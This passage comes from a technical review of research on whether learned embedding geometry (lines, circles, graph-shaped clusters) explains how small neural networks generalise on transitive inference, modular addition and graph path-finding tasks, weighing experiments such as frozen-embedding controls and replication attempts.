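pₖ = λ(sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + … + s_N)

The positions still average zero, so the sum on the right is largest for the middle gap, because it includes all the positive positions and none of the negative ones. The model's confidence is therefore lowest for the middle pair, so the middle gap is the smallest. Intuitively, widening the middle gap requires moving half the items further out, while widening an end gap requires moving only one.

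With four items and λ = 0.1, the positions are about −1.96, −0.55, 0.55 and 1.96, so the outer gaps are about 1.4 and the middle gap is about 1.1. With λ = 0.001, the gaps are about 4.9, 4.6 and 4.9. As weight decay gets weaker, the gaps become more even relative to their size and approach the equal spacing derived from the margin argument.

Both versions assume that the network compares positions along a single direction, and the generalisation follows mostly from that assumption. If the model subtracts positions, any set of positions that fits the neighbouring pairs also puts every distant pair in the right order. For example, a model that placed four items at 0, 1, 5 and 6 would generalise perfectly, however much their embeddings varied at right angles to the line. Weight decay makes the arrangement tidier but isn't needed for the generalisation. The argument does not explain why a transformer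 would subtract positions when it could store 28 separate answers.

It also cannot explain why the line fades later in training, as Singh acknowledges. If the line were the solution with the smallest weights across the whole network, longer training under weight decay should preserve it. Singh reports that runs without weight decay never became organised. That doesn't hold for transitive inference in general, since Russin and colleagues trained without weight decay.

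### Order without an embedding table

Geerts and colleagues used seven items and a two-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers. The inputs were image features that stayed fixed during training. The researchers assigned the ranking to the images at random, so it was unrelated to how the images looked. The model could therefore represent order only after the input.

When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the model scored above chance on untrained pairs at every distance. It did better the further apart the items were, and best on pairs that included an end item. Ten runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern. In the final-layer hidden states, the first principal component arranged the pairs by signed distance, from "far below" through the neighbouring pairs to "far above".

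When each prompt used a new ranking and training questions covered only neighbouring pairs, the model learned to use an induction circuit to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It performed at chance on untrained pairs that did not include an item from either end of the ranking. When training included distant pairs, the model could do the task but showed no distance effect.

A third model first learned linear regression from examples in the prompt. It then answered the ordering task transitively, with no further training.

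| Training | Untrained pairs with no end item | Distance effect | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking, stored in weights | above chance | yes | 41% |
| New ranking in every prompt, neighbours only | chance | no | 73% |
| Linear regression in the prompt | above chance | yes | 72% |

The model that failed has the highest variance share (last column), so a high share does not by itself show that a model generalises. Its first component separates the "higher" training pairs from the "lower" ones, which accounts for much of the variance but gives no information about distant pairs. The models that generalised differ from it in how the pairs are ordered along the component.

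Geerts and colleagues then tested large language models, including versions of Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5, on questions about chains of 20 items. They told the models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and to answer only yes or no. The number-line instruction gave better results in every model except the smallest, and it helped most when the order in the prompt contradicted real-world knowledge. They take this as support for the idea that linear geometry matters. But the items' token embeddings are the same whichever instruction precedes them, so the difference must arise in later processing, which nobody measured. The circle instruction may also have given worse results simply because the phrase "a circle from smallest to largest" is confusing.

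### Ranks in the readout

The fixed-ranking model's success can be explained without any ordered arrangement of the inputs. If four items have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), every pair is the same distance apart, so there is no order for PCA to find. A model can still compare two items by learning a single list of four weights and subtracting one item's weighted sum from the other's. The smallest weights that keep neighbours' sums 1 apart are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and these also order the distant pairs correctly. Singh's calculation gives the same ordering, but it changes the embeddings and keeps the readout fixed.

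Yang and Maass (2026), in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, trained a single model neuron in much this way. Each time it got a neighbouring pair wrong, or right by too small a margin, they added a small multiple of the difference between the two items' vectors to its weights. For ten items, it needed about 94 updates on average to get the whole order right. The method also worked when the item vectors overlapped slightly. Training used no weight decay, but the neuron's ranks were still stretched at the ends, because updates push end items only outwards and middle items both ways. The stretched ends in Singh's plot may therefore result partly from how training proceeds, as well as from the balance between loss and weight decay.

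A single neuron has no choice but to rank the items. A transformer could memorise pairs instead, and the theory of Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, helps explain why a network with that option might still learn ranks. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, restate it for a network whose hidden layer has random weights that never change. Only the final readout learns, with a penalty on the size of its weights. They show that the hidden layer's response to a pair amounts to a part for each item separately plus a part specific to that combination. The answer for items i and j is then

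rᵢ − rⱼ + tᵢⱼ

where rᵢ is a learned rank and tᵢⱼ is an entry for that pair alone. For a pair that never appeared in training, the entry is zero and only the ranks are left.

A simplified version with four items shows why the ranks appear. Each item has one rank, and each neighbouring pair has one entry. The answer for every neighbouring pair (higher item minus lower) must be 1, and the ranks and entries are chosen to make the sum of their squares as small as possible.

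| Storage | Ranks, lowest to highest | Pair entries | Total of squares | Answers for untrained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair entries only | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ranks only | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Cheapest mixture | −4/7, −1/7, 1/7, 4/7 | 4/7, 5/7, 4/7 | 13/7 ≈ 1.86 | 5/7, 5/7, 8/7 |

Pure memorisation incurs a smaller penalty on weight size than pure ranking here, but a mixture of the two incurs a smaller penalty than either. Pair entries supply more than half of each trained answer, and the small ranks that remain are enough to order all the untrained pairs correctly. The answer is also larger for the pair three places apart than for the pairs two places apart, which is the distance effect. The gaps between ranks are 3/7, 2/7 and 3/7, so the gaps at the ends are wider than the one in the middle. The inputs stay fixed throughout. The weight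 penalty contributes to generalisation here, because without it the network could fit the training data with pair entries alone.

How much the network memorises depends on its hidden layer, which Cheng and Lippl describe with a number α. This is 0 if the layer represents the two items entirely separately and 1 if it responds only to specific combinations. At 1 the network is a lookup table and cannot generalise. A typical layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) has an α of about 0.15. For an ordinary chain, generalisation doesn't depend much on the value of α. It does when one training pair contradicts the order, for example if the shortest of several people is recorded as taller than the tallest. If α is too small, the network can't learn the exception, but the wrong combination of α and penalty makes it misjudge other pairs. In this theory, the geometry that matters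 is how the network combines two items, and the items themselves need not be in order.

Networks with unordered inputs can also generalise from neighbouring comparisons, so a line of token embeddings is not necessary. This counts against the claim that such a line explains why models generalise. Singh's transformer might still depend on its line, since a network that trains its embeddings could reach a different solution from one that can't. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes networks that generalise perfectly by different means. Singh did not try freezing the embeddings, which would be easy in a model this small.

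Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, froze random embeddings in a one-layer transformer, but their task did not test order. They arranged the items in several separate chains, trained the network on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested it on longer distances. In every example labelled false, the two items came from different chains, so the network only had to recognise whether two items belonged to the same chain. It had no information about which item came first, and its attention was close to uniform, so it would have had trouble distinguishing "A then B" from "B then A" anyway.

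Even this easier task generalised well only when there were few chains. Accuracy on longer distances fell roughly with the square of the number of chains, and with 50 chains of ten items the network rejected nearly all the longer pairs it should have accepted. Tong and colleagues trace this to the solution that keeps the right and wrong answers as far apart as possible for weights of a given size. In this solution, some hidden units count as evidence that two items come from different chains. Training keeps their activity low for nearby items in the same chain but not for items further apart, and their influence grows with the number of chains. A preference for small weights therefore does not guarantee generalisation when the inputs are fixed, because generalisation also depends on what the network has to compute from those inputs. Tong and colleagues did not train the same network with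 adjustable embeddings, so it is unclear whether a learned arrangement would have prevented the failure.

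## Modular addition and embeddings arranged in circles

Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. For a neural network, this is only a fact about three tokens, "5", "9" and "2". Nothing in the training data indicates that 5 comes after 4, or that the tokens are numbers. If someone renamed every token at random, the network would face the same problem.

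But the facts constrain one another. Suppose training includes 4 + 1 = 5, 1 + 9 = 10 and 4 + 10 = 2, but leaves out 5 + 9. Since 5 is 4 + 1, the missing sum is 4 + 1 + 9, which is 4 + 10, which is 2. This inference assumes that regrouping the numbers doesn't change the total, which the training examples don't guarantee, just as they don't guarantee transitivity in the ordering task.

Researchers usually split the pairs into training and test sets at random. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, uses a modulus of 97, which gives 9,409 pairs. It trains networks on 1,882 of them and tests them on the other 7,527. With a larger training share, the networks generalise without grokking.

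### From parallelograms to waves

Power and colleagues first saw grokking on tasks of this kind, and other researchers soon looked to the embeddings for an explanation. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, used a toy network that adds the two embeddings together before doing anything else. It learned ordinary addition, with no wrapping. Write E₅ for the embedding of 5, and suppose that

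E₅ + E₉ = E₄ + E₁₀

The four embeddings are then the corners of a parallelogram, and the network receives the same vector for 5 + 9 as for 4 + 10, so once it has learned one answer, it has also learned the other.

Liu and colleagues' representation quality index is the share of possible parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. It is 1 for numbers spaced evenly along a line and almost certainly 0 for random embeddings. They could also predict the toy network's accuracy on the whole dataset from its embeddings. Geometry explains generalisation unusually directly here, but only because they built the network to add the embeddings first, which a transformer need not do.

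Nanda and colleagues worked out what one transformer did. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of a few waves, and a pair of waves at the same frequency makes a circle:

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face. Other frequencies change their order. For example, k = 5 puts 1 at five o'clock and 2 at ten o'clock. A 128-dimensional embedding has room for several circles in separate planes. This network, which added modulo 113, used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

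One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore the best wrong ones. The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer. With a single circle, the two highest-scoring wrong answers get 0.998. If the network adds the scores from all five circles with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and no wrong answer gets more than 2.6, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

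Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the waves they expected to find there. Of the 512 feed-forward neurons, 433 closely followed products and sums of waves at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activity with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made performance much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

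These interventions acted on neurons and output scores, not on the embedding table. They show that the network computes its answers with waves at these frequencies. We can infer fairly safely that the waves come from the embeddings, since the table contains little else.

### 5 + 9 by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the "clock" algorithm. On a clock face the numbers are 30° apart, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°:

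E₅ = (−0.87, 0.5) and E₉ = (0, −1)

The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. But the network has coordinates rather than angles, so it has to combine them by multiplication:

cos(150° + 270°) = cos 150° cos 270° − sin 150° sin 270° = (−0.87)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(150° + 270°) = sin 150° cos 270° + cos 150° sin 270° = (0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. The unembedding then compares it with the position of every candidate. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

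Most parts of a transformer cannot easily multiply two inputs, but attention can to some extent, because its weights depend on the tokens. If the weights were constant, attention could only add the vectors.

### The same sum by averaging

Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with fixed, equal attention weights. It still learned to add modulo 59, and its embeddings still formed circles. They call its method the "pizza" algorithm because it works with points inside the circle and divides the disc into slices.

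The network starts by averaging the two vectors. For 5 and 9 the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies half a radius from the centre at 210°, halfway between 150° and 270°. To get the answer, the network has to double this angle to 420°, which is 60° again.

Doubling an angle takes no multiplication of one input by the other, only absolute values. A pair of ReLU units can produce these, since one passes on the positive part of a number and the other the negative part. Call the average (x, y). A simple version of the calculation is

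|x| − |y| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = (0.68 − 0.18)/1.41 = 0.35

The new vector (0.18, 0.35) points at about 63°, and the nearest number is 2. The trained network used a more complicated combination. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the feed-forward layer on every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this doesn't explain how the layer does it. They propose that the neurons carry out a kind of numerical integration. Each neuron responds to the average along a different direction, and with enough directions the errors largely cancel.

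The absolute values also deal with another difficulty. The average for 1 + 1 lies at 30° and the average for 7 + 7 at 210°, yet both sums equal 2. All pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle brings the two halves of the line together. What differs along the line is the distance from the centre, and the pizza score shrinks with it:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

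The clock score is the second factor alone. All the sums below equal 2 modulo 12.

| Sum | Steps apart on the circle | Direction of the average | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 30° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 4 | 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | none | 1 | 0 |

The last sum fails because 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. So is the average of 5 and 11, whose sum is 4, and of 3 and 9, whose sum is 0. A network that has only the average must therefore give the same output for all three sums. Pairs of opposite numbers also form the only parallelograms on a circle, apart from trivial ones that use the same two numbers in both pairs, so the explanation that worked for Liu's toy network does not apply here. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the averages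 of the most nearly opposite pairs are less than 3% of a radius from the centre.

Using more circles solves the problem, because a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found a network that had, for each main circle, a second one with twice the frequency. At twice the frequency, 4 and 10 are both at 240° on the clock face. Reversing that direction gives 60°, the position of 2 on the original circle.

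### How Zhong and colleagues told the two apart

One of their tests compares the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the two input embeddings, which describe how the score would change if each embedding moved slightly. If a network averages its inputs, a small change to either has the same effect, so the gradients match. If it multiplies them, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is, so the gradients can differ. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in a standard transformer.

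The other test checks whether the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b. Zhong and colleagues divide the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if the difference accounts for most of the variation, as the pizza formula implies, and near 1 if it accounts for very little. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with standard attention.

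They also edited the embeddings, a test missing from Nanda's study. They kept only a few principal components of the embedding table and left the rest of the network unchanged. With three circles left, the standard transformer still got every sum right. The fixed-attention network got 91.4% right with three circles and 32.8% with one. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts for near-opposite pairs. A network that used its embeddings as arbitrary keys would not be expected to fail in this pattern. This is good evidence that the later layers use the circles, and for the fixed-attention network it also shows how they use them.

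Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention set somewhere between fixed and standard. Those with stronger attention mostly behaved like clocks and those with weaker attention like pizzas, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention to behave like clocks. All these networks had circular embeddings and answered every validation question correctly, so neither a plot of the embeddings nor the validation accuracy would have distinguished clocks from pizzas. Networks with circular embeddings can therefore add in different ways, and the method determines which sums a network is likely to get wrong.

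Perfect accuracy also didn't require embeddings that passed their test for circles. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and about 10% of their two-layer transformers passed. These figures probably understate how common circles are, because the test requires each of the first four principal components to be a single clean wave, and PCA can mix two circles if they have similar variance. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, similarly traced the loops and figures of eight in some plots to plotting two components that came from circles with different frequencies.

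### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets someone find a number from its remainders. For example, the sum 5 + 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, which makes 2 the only possibility.

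A wave that repeats every three numbers gives the first list, and one that repeats every four gives the second. If the modulus is prime, no wave repeats evenly like this, but each is still high for some answers and low for others. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks combine several such approximate lists until a single answer stands out. They estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. With convenient constants, the estimate for a modulus of 113 is a little under five, and Nanda's network used five.

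McCracken and colleagues studied networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, under a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. Over much of that range, the networks remained perfectly accurate after the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves. But the researchers describe the algorithm as a template and accept that very different circuits, including clocks and pizzas, can carry it out. A theory this general is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues found.

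Several of the same researchers disagree with Zhong more directly in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally in training. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group across all pairs of numbers. In both transformers that Zhong's team had published, two principal components accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, which is what averaging produces. They found much the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

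This doesn't necessarily conflict with the multiplied waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the neurons. They measured the neurons' activity after the ReLU, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured its input, and the ReLU can itself turn a sum of waves into something close to a product. Attention may therefore do much less of the multiplying than it does in the clock account.

Still, "the same algorithm" goes too far. Their theorem excludes the clock by assuming that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products, so the case for a single algorithm rests on their measurements. In the networks with standard attention, they found some neurons with a product term, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Gradient similarity also still differed on average between the two kinds of transformer, though some individual networks overlapped.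 Zhong's standard transformer scored 33%. A network working only from the average would score 100%, and an exact clock would score zero averaged over all pairs, because its similarity is cos(w(a − b)), so the transformer seems to have been neither. Researchers haven't settled the matter, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still presents the clock and the pizza as separate solutions.

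The broader lesson holds even if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the transformers, because two of their other networks, both without attention, illustrate it. Both arrange their embeddings in circles, but one adds the two input embeddings and the other keeps them separate by placing them side by side. In the first, the neurons' inputs form a disc, and the neurons respond weakly to pairs of numbers opposite each other on the circle. In the second, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), with one angle for each number, and the neurons respond about equally to all pairs. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened torus and reasonably count both as one family of solutions. But someone who had only the embeddings could not tell which network would have difficulty with 4 + 10.

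### Why training produces circles

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the usefulness of circles for modular addition does not explain why training finds them. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer an explanation based on weight decay. Classifiers often place each class equally far from all the others. For addition modulo 97, this arrangement would take 96 dimensions, while a circle takes only two. They calculate that spreading the answers out this way reduces the prediction error by an amount that stays bounded however many answers there are, while a circle's smaller weights reduce the weight-decay penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of answers. With a large modulus, even mild weight decay should therefore favour the circle.

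In their account, the unembedding vectors organise first. The gradient that reaches a hidden state is always a weighted sum of unembedding vectors, so if those all lie in one plane, training can only push the hidden state within that plane. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks whatever lies outside it, and the embeddings end up in a matching circle. (Hwang and Park tell the story differently, with the network learning the task's symmetries before any circle appears.)

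The theory is incomplete because Tan and colleagues observed the plane but did not derive it. It also describes only one circle, while Nanda's network used five. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles depends on the architecture. If a network with one hidden layer receives each number as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, it learns every available frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding table reduces that number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

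Those networks are also relevant to whether generalisation requires a circle in the embeddings. Their inputs contain no circle, but the networks learn circles in the first weight matrix, which is the first place they can. This matrix acts as an embedding table, and its weights follow the same waves.

### A transformer small enough to draw

Even the best of these accounts summarises a 128-dimensional space through selected directions, and anything outside them is easy to miss. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) avoids this by training a transformer with two-dimensional embeddings, so that a flat plot shows every vector in full. The model reads a sequence of numbers from 0 to 10 and "+" symbols, and after each "+" it has to produce the most recent even number. The "+" is only a cue, and the task involves no addition.

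The token embeddings form groups, not a circle. The even numbers are spread out, the odd numbers sit close together, and "+" is far from both. This suits the task, since the model must distinguish the even numbers but never has to produce a particular odd number after a "+". The position vectors lie in order roughly along a line, which lets the model track how recent each token is.

In the sequence 4, 1, +, 4, 6, 9, 5, +, the next token should be 6. Attention compares a query vector from the final "+" with a key vector from each earlier position. Training has placed the keys so that even numbers match the query better than odd ones, and later positions better than earlier ones, so the 6 gets most of the weight. Mahajne and Moldwin mapped which token the output layers predict at every point of the plane. The vector for "+" starts in a part of the plane where those layers predict even numbers,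 and attention moves it into the region for 6 by adding the value vector from the 6.

This traces how the model gets from the embeddings to the answer, except in the feed-forward and output layers, whose behaviour the researchers plot but don't break down into individual neurons. It is less informative about generalisation because, although the model gets nearly all new sequences right, the task doesn't require it to infer an untrained relation between two items. Mahajne and Moldwin also analysed only one training run, so it isn't clear whether retraining on the same task would produce the same arrangement.

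## Finding paths in a memorised graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on arbitrary graphs and found that the embeddings took on the shape of the graph, and that the models could answer questions about nodes several links apart. This happened even though the links in such a graph have no pattern that lets a network work out missing ones, as rankings and addition tables do. Knowing that node 461 is next to node 33 gives no clue about which node is next to 902, so a network might be expected to store each link as a separate fact.

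Their main task uses a path-star graph. It has a root in the middle and a large number of arms, all the same length, which never branch or meet. The node numbers are random, so one arm might run

root – 17 – 902 – 33 – 461

where 461 is the leaf. Training mixes two kinds of example. Edge examples are pairs such as "33 461" and "461 33", and they cover every link in the graph in both directions. Path examples give a leaf, followed by the whole path from the root out to it. (A few filler tokens after the leaf give the model extra computation before it has to answer.) The path examples cover 75% of the arms. The test asks for the paths to the remaining leaves, and the model has seen the links on those paths only one at a time.

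Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the first node after the root. Once the model has produced 17, the next node has to be 902, and the model has memorised that link. But to choose 17 from all the nodes next to the root, the model must know which arm 461 is on, and no single link contains that information. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also reports that the first link is harder to learn than the rest for models trained on a variant of the same graph.

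The largest graphs had 10,000 arms, so a random guess at the first node would be right 0.01% of the time. A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch found the paths to unseen leaves with far higher accuracy, and it made no mistakes on some graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues then trained models to predict only the first node, so that they could not use the rest of the path for hints, and accuracy on unseen leaves still reached 100% in the best case. Mamba, a sequence model that keeps a running state instead of using attention, did about as well. Models that instead receive a new path-star graph in each prompt do no better than chance, even on small graphs.

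The paper describes graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and paths of 6 to 10 hops. It counts the root in a path's length, so the leaf is four to eight links from the first node after the root. That is still much further than the two-step questions in most earlier work. The transformer also scored above chance on a harder graph in which the arms keep branching, although it did much worse when the test paths came from branches with no training paths.

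### A lookup table or a map

In an associative memory, the score that the model gives node v when asked for a neighbour of node u is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ

where Φ(u) is the embedding of u and the sum runs over all linked pairs a and b. If the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every term in the sum vanishes except the one that matches the question. The score is therefore 1 for linked nodes and 0 for all others. Random embeddings in a high-dimensional space are close enough to right angles for this to work approximately. Researchers still use this model of memory, for example in *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), which studies how the choice of training algorithm affects what such a matrix learns.

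A geometric memory in its simplest form needs no matrix:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The embeddings alone must now encode the links, so the embeddings of linked nodes must point in similar directions. Nodes a few links apart then tend to have fairly similar embeddings too, so the score reflects distance in the graph even for pairs that never appeared together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the two memories to a table of neighbouring countries and an atlas.

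The difference matters in the path-star task because the table gives leaf 461 a score of 0 with node 17 and with each of the other 9,999 nodes next to the root. To find the right one, the model has to look up 461's neighbour on the root side, then that node's neighbour, and so on. A transformer with enough layers could do these lookups one after another, but this is hard to learn when training checks only the final answer. A model that gets two of three lookups right still ends up at the wrong node, and its loss is no lower than if it had got all three wrong. Training therefore can't improve the model gradually, and the number of possible sequences of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path.

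This argument is plausible but unproved for the path-star task. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that most theoretical results of this kind show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not how hard a particular function is.

With a suitable geometry, the model does not have to learn a sequence of lookups. Suppose each arm has its own vector, z, and all the nodes on that arm have embeddings close to it. The model then only has to find which node next to the root has the embedding most similar to the leaf's. This takes one comparison however long the arm is.

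The trained embeddings have roughly this form. A heatmap comparing leaves with first nodes has a clear diagonal, so a leaf is more similar to the first node of its own arm than to those of other arms. The diagonal also appears for arms that had no path examples. The arrangement therefore accompanies success, but a heatmap can't show that the 12-layer network finds its answers by comparing embeddings. A direct test would be to move a leaf's embedding into another arm's cluster and check whether the answer changes to match. The paper relies on changes to training instead.

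### Links alone, and no weight decay

The path examples might have produced the clusters, since grouping nodes by arm would help a model name the right arm. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore trained models on edge examples only. The diagonal still appeared, and it was stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. When they then trained these models to name the first node, accuracy on unseen leaves rose to a high peak and then collapsed. The peak suggests that training on edges alone had produced a usable arrangement, although the later training could also have changed the embeddings.

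The same result appeared on four graphs small enough to plot: a path-star with four arms, a 4 × 4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces. The models were one-layer transformers, small Mamba models and a plain network with an embedding table, one matrix and an unembedding that shares the embedding table. All of them developed embeddings that reflected the graph, although they were trained only on its links.

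The geometry can develop on the ring without weight decay, although weight decay could encourage it by penalising the table too heavily. The plain network developed the geometry there with no weight decay and no dropout (a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training). The researchers checked this with the modified network described earlier, in which the middle matrix can only rescale the embeddings along their main directions. Every node's neighbours still outscored all other nodes by at least 7.87.

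That result depended on the scale of the initial embeddings, whose coordinates had a standard deviation of 0.02, as is usual in GPT-style models. With a standard deviation of 1 and a low learning rate, the same network learned a lookup table instead. Its embeddings stayed at right angles to one another, and the margin was −0.75. A higher learning rate, strong weight decay and dropout each made the memory more geometric again.

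In 512 dimensions, these two starting points correspond to vectors of length about 0.45 and 23. Long random vectors already work well as keys, so the network can fit the links without moving them much. Short vectors have to grow, and training determines the direction of that growth. This is probably part of the explanation. It also means the geometry that forms "without pressure" in this experiment still depends on small starting weights. The researchers mention the connection to similar effects in studies of grokking but don't consider it settled.

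### What freezing the embeddings shows

To test whether the small networks could store the links without a learned geometry, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the networks' embeddings at random values and trained the rest as before. The networks still learned every link. In the plain network, only the middle matrix could change, so it must have been acting as a lookup table. The large models probably have room for such a table too. The paper cites a theoretical result that a layer reading 384-dimensional embeddings can store roughly 384², or about 147,000, associations. The graph with 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 associations, counting both directions.

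So a lookup table is possible, but a network with trainable embeddings builds something else. What matters for generalisation is whether a model restricted to random embeddings can still find paths. To test this, the researchers froze the token embeddings of the 12-layer transformer and trained it on the path-star task for 50,000 epochs (passes through the training data), trying a range of settings. It failed, whereas the ordinary model's accuracy starts to rise after only a couple of thousand epochs.

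Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to testing whether the arrangement is why a model generalises. The result is what we would expect if the arrangement were necessary. The later layers also did not build a replacement in the hidden states, although in principle they could have.

But freezing the table changes more than the arrangement of the embeddings. For a graph with 50,000 nodes, the table has about 19 million numbers and the 12 layers have about 21 million, so freezing it removes nearly half of the trainable parameters. The model also uses the table for its unembedding, so freezing it fixed the output vectors at random values too. The paper does not report whether the frozen model had learned the links. If it hadn't, its failure on paths is little evidence about whether it could combine links. The researchers did not run the control described earlier, with embeddings frozen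 in a successful model's arrangement.

Poveda (2026) ran into this problem in *Geometric Memory Reproduction*, an attempted replication for a summer event in which participants used coding agents to reproduce conference papers on a small computing budget (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). Poveda trained the same type of transformer on a much smaller graph. The graph's counts of links and paths fit a tree of 1,111 nodes that branches ten ways at each step, not a path-star. The ordinary model got about 60% of paths right and the frozen model got none. But the frozen model also got only 0.5% of the links right, and it trained for 400 epochs, compared with 2,500 for the ordinary model.

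Poveda also trained both versions to name only the first node, on a tree with 22 nodes and three main branches. This comparison is fairer because the frozen model had learned nearly all the links. It scored 48% on them, and no model could score above 52% because many nodes have several correct neighbours and only the top prediction counts. The ordinary model finished at 100% and the frozen model at 33%, which is what guessing among three branches would give. However, the tree has only 12 leaves, so if a quarter of them were held out for testing, as in the larger run, 33% is one correct answer out of three. The frozen model had also answered every test question correctly at an earlier checkpoint.

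Results were worse on trees of two to six levels, where neither version found any complete path to an unseen leaf. *Geometric Memory* (Poveda, 2026), a shorter summary, reports a run with 1,000 arms that stopped at epoch 1,231 of 10,000 because the money ran out. By then it had reached 100% on training paths and 0% on test paths. The original models began to improve only later in training, so this run neither confirms nor contradicts the original result. Nobody in this event repeated the experiment at full scale.

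### The table is easier to find

In wide networks, training reaches a lookup table faster than a geometry, so speed can't explain why training would favour a geometry. If the embeddings are fixed, the matrix that most directly raises the scores of linked pairs is the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over those pairs. This matrix is the lookup table, and a single large training step can write most of it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the plain network with frozen embeddings fitted the small graphs in two steps, while a geometry took around 100 steps or more to form when the embeddings could change.

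The two numbers are not perfectly comparable, because the two-step fit used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no geometry formed, and the geometric runs used lower rates. With 32-dimensional embeddings instead of 512, fitting the table for the path-star or the grid took about 500 steps. Still, a network with spare capacity can clearly fit a table first and does not have to keep that solution. The researchers see the same sequence in grokking.

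They also argue that the geometry is no more compact than the table. The table has one entry of 1 per link, so the squares of its entries add up to the number of links. In a geometric memory, each embedding needs a length of about 1 for linked nodes to score above the rest, so the squares add up to at least the number of nodes. A ring has as many links as nodes, and a path-star has one fewer link than nodes, so the totals are nearly equal. If the table has to store both directions of each link separately, its total doubles. This comparison leaves out the embeddings that the table uses as keys. Ordinary weight decay would penalise those too, so the argument is more convincing for networks trained without it. They accept that some other measure of simplicity might still favour the geometry.

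### Eigenvectors of a small graph

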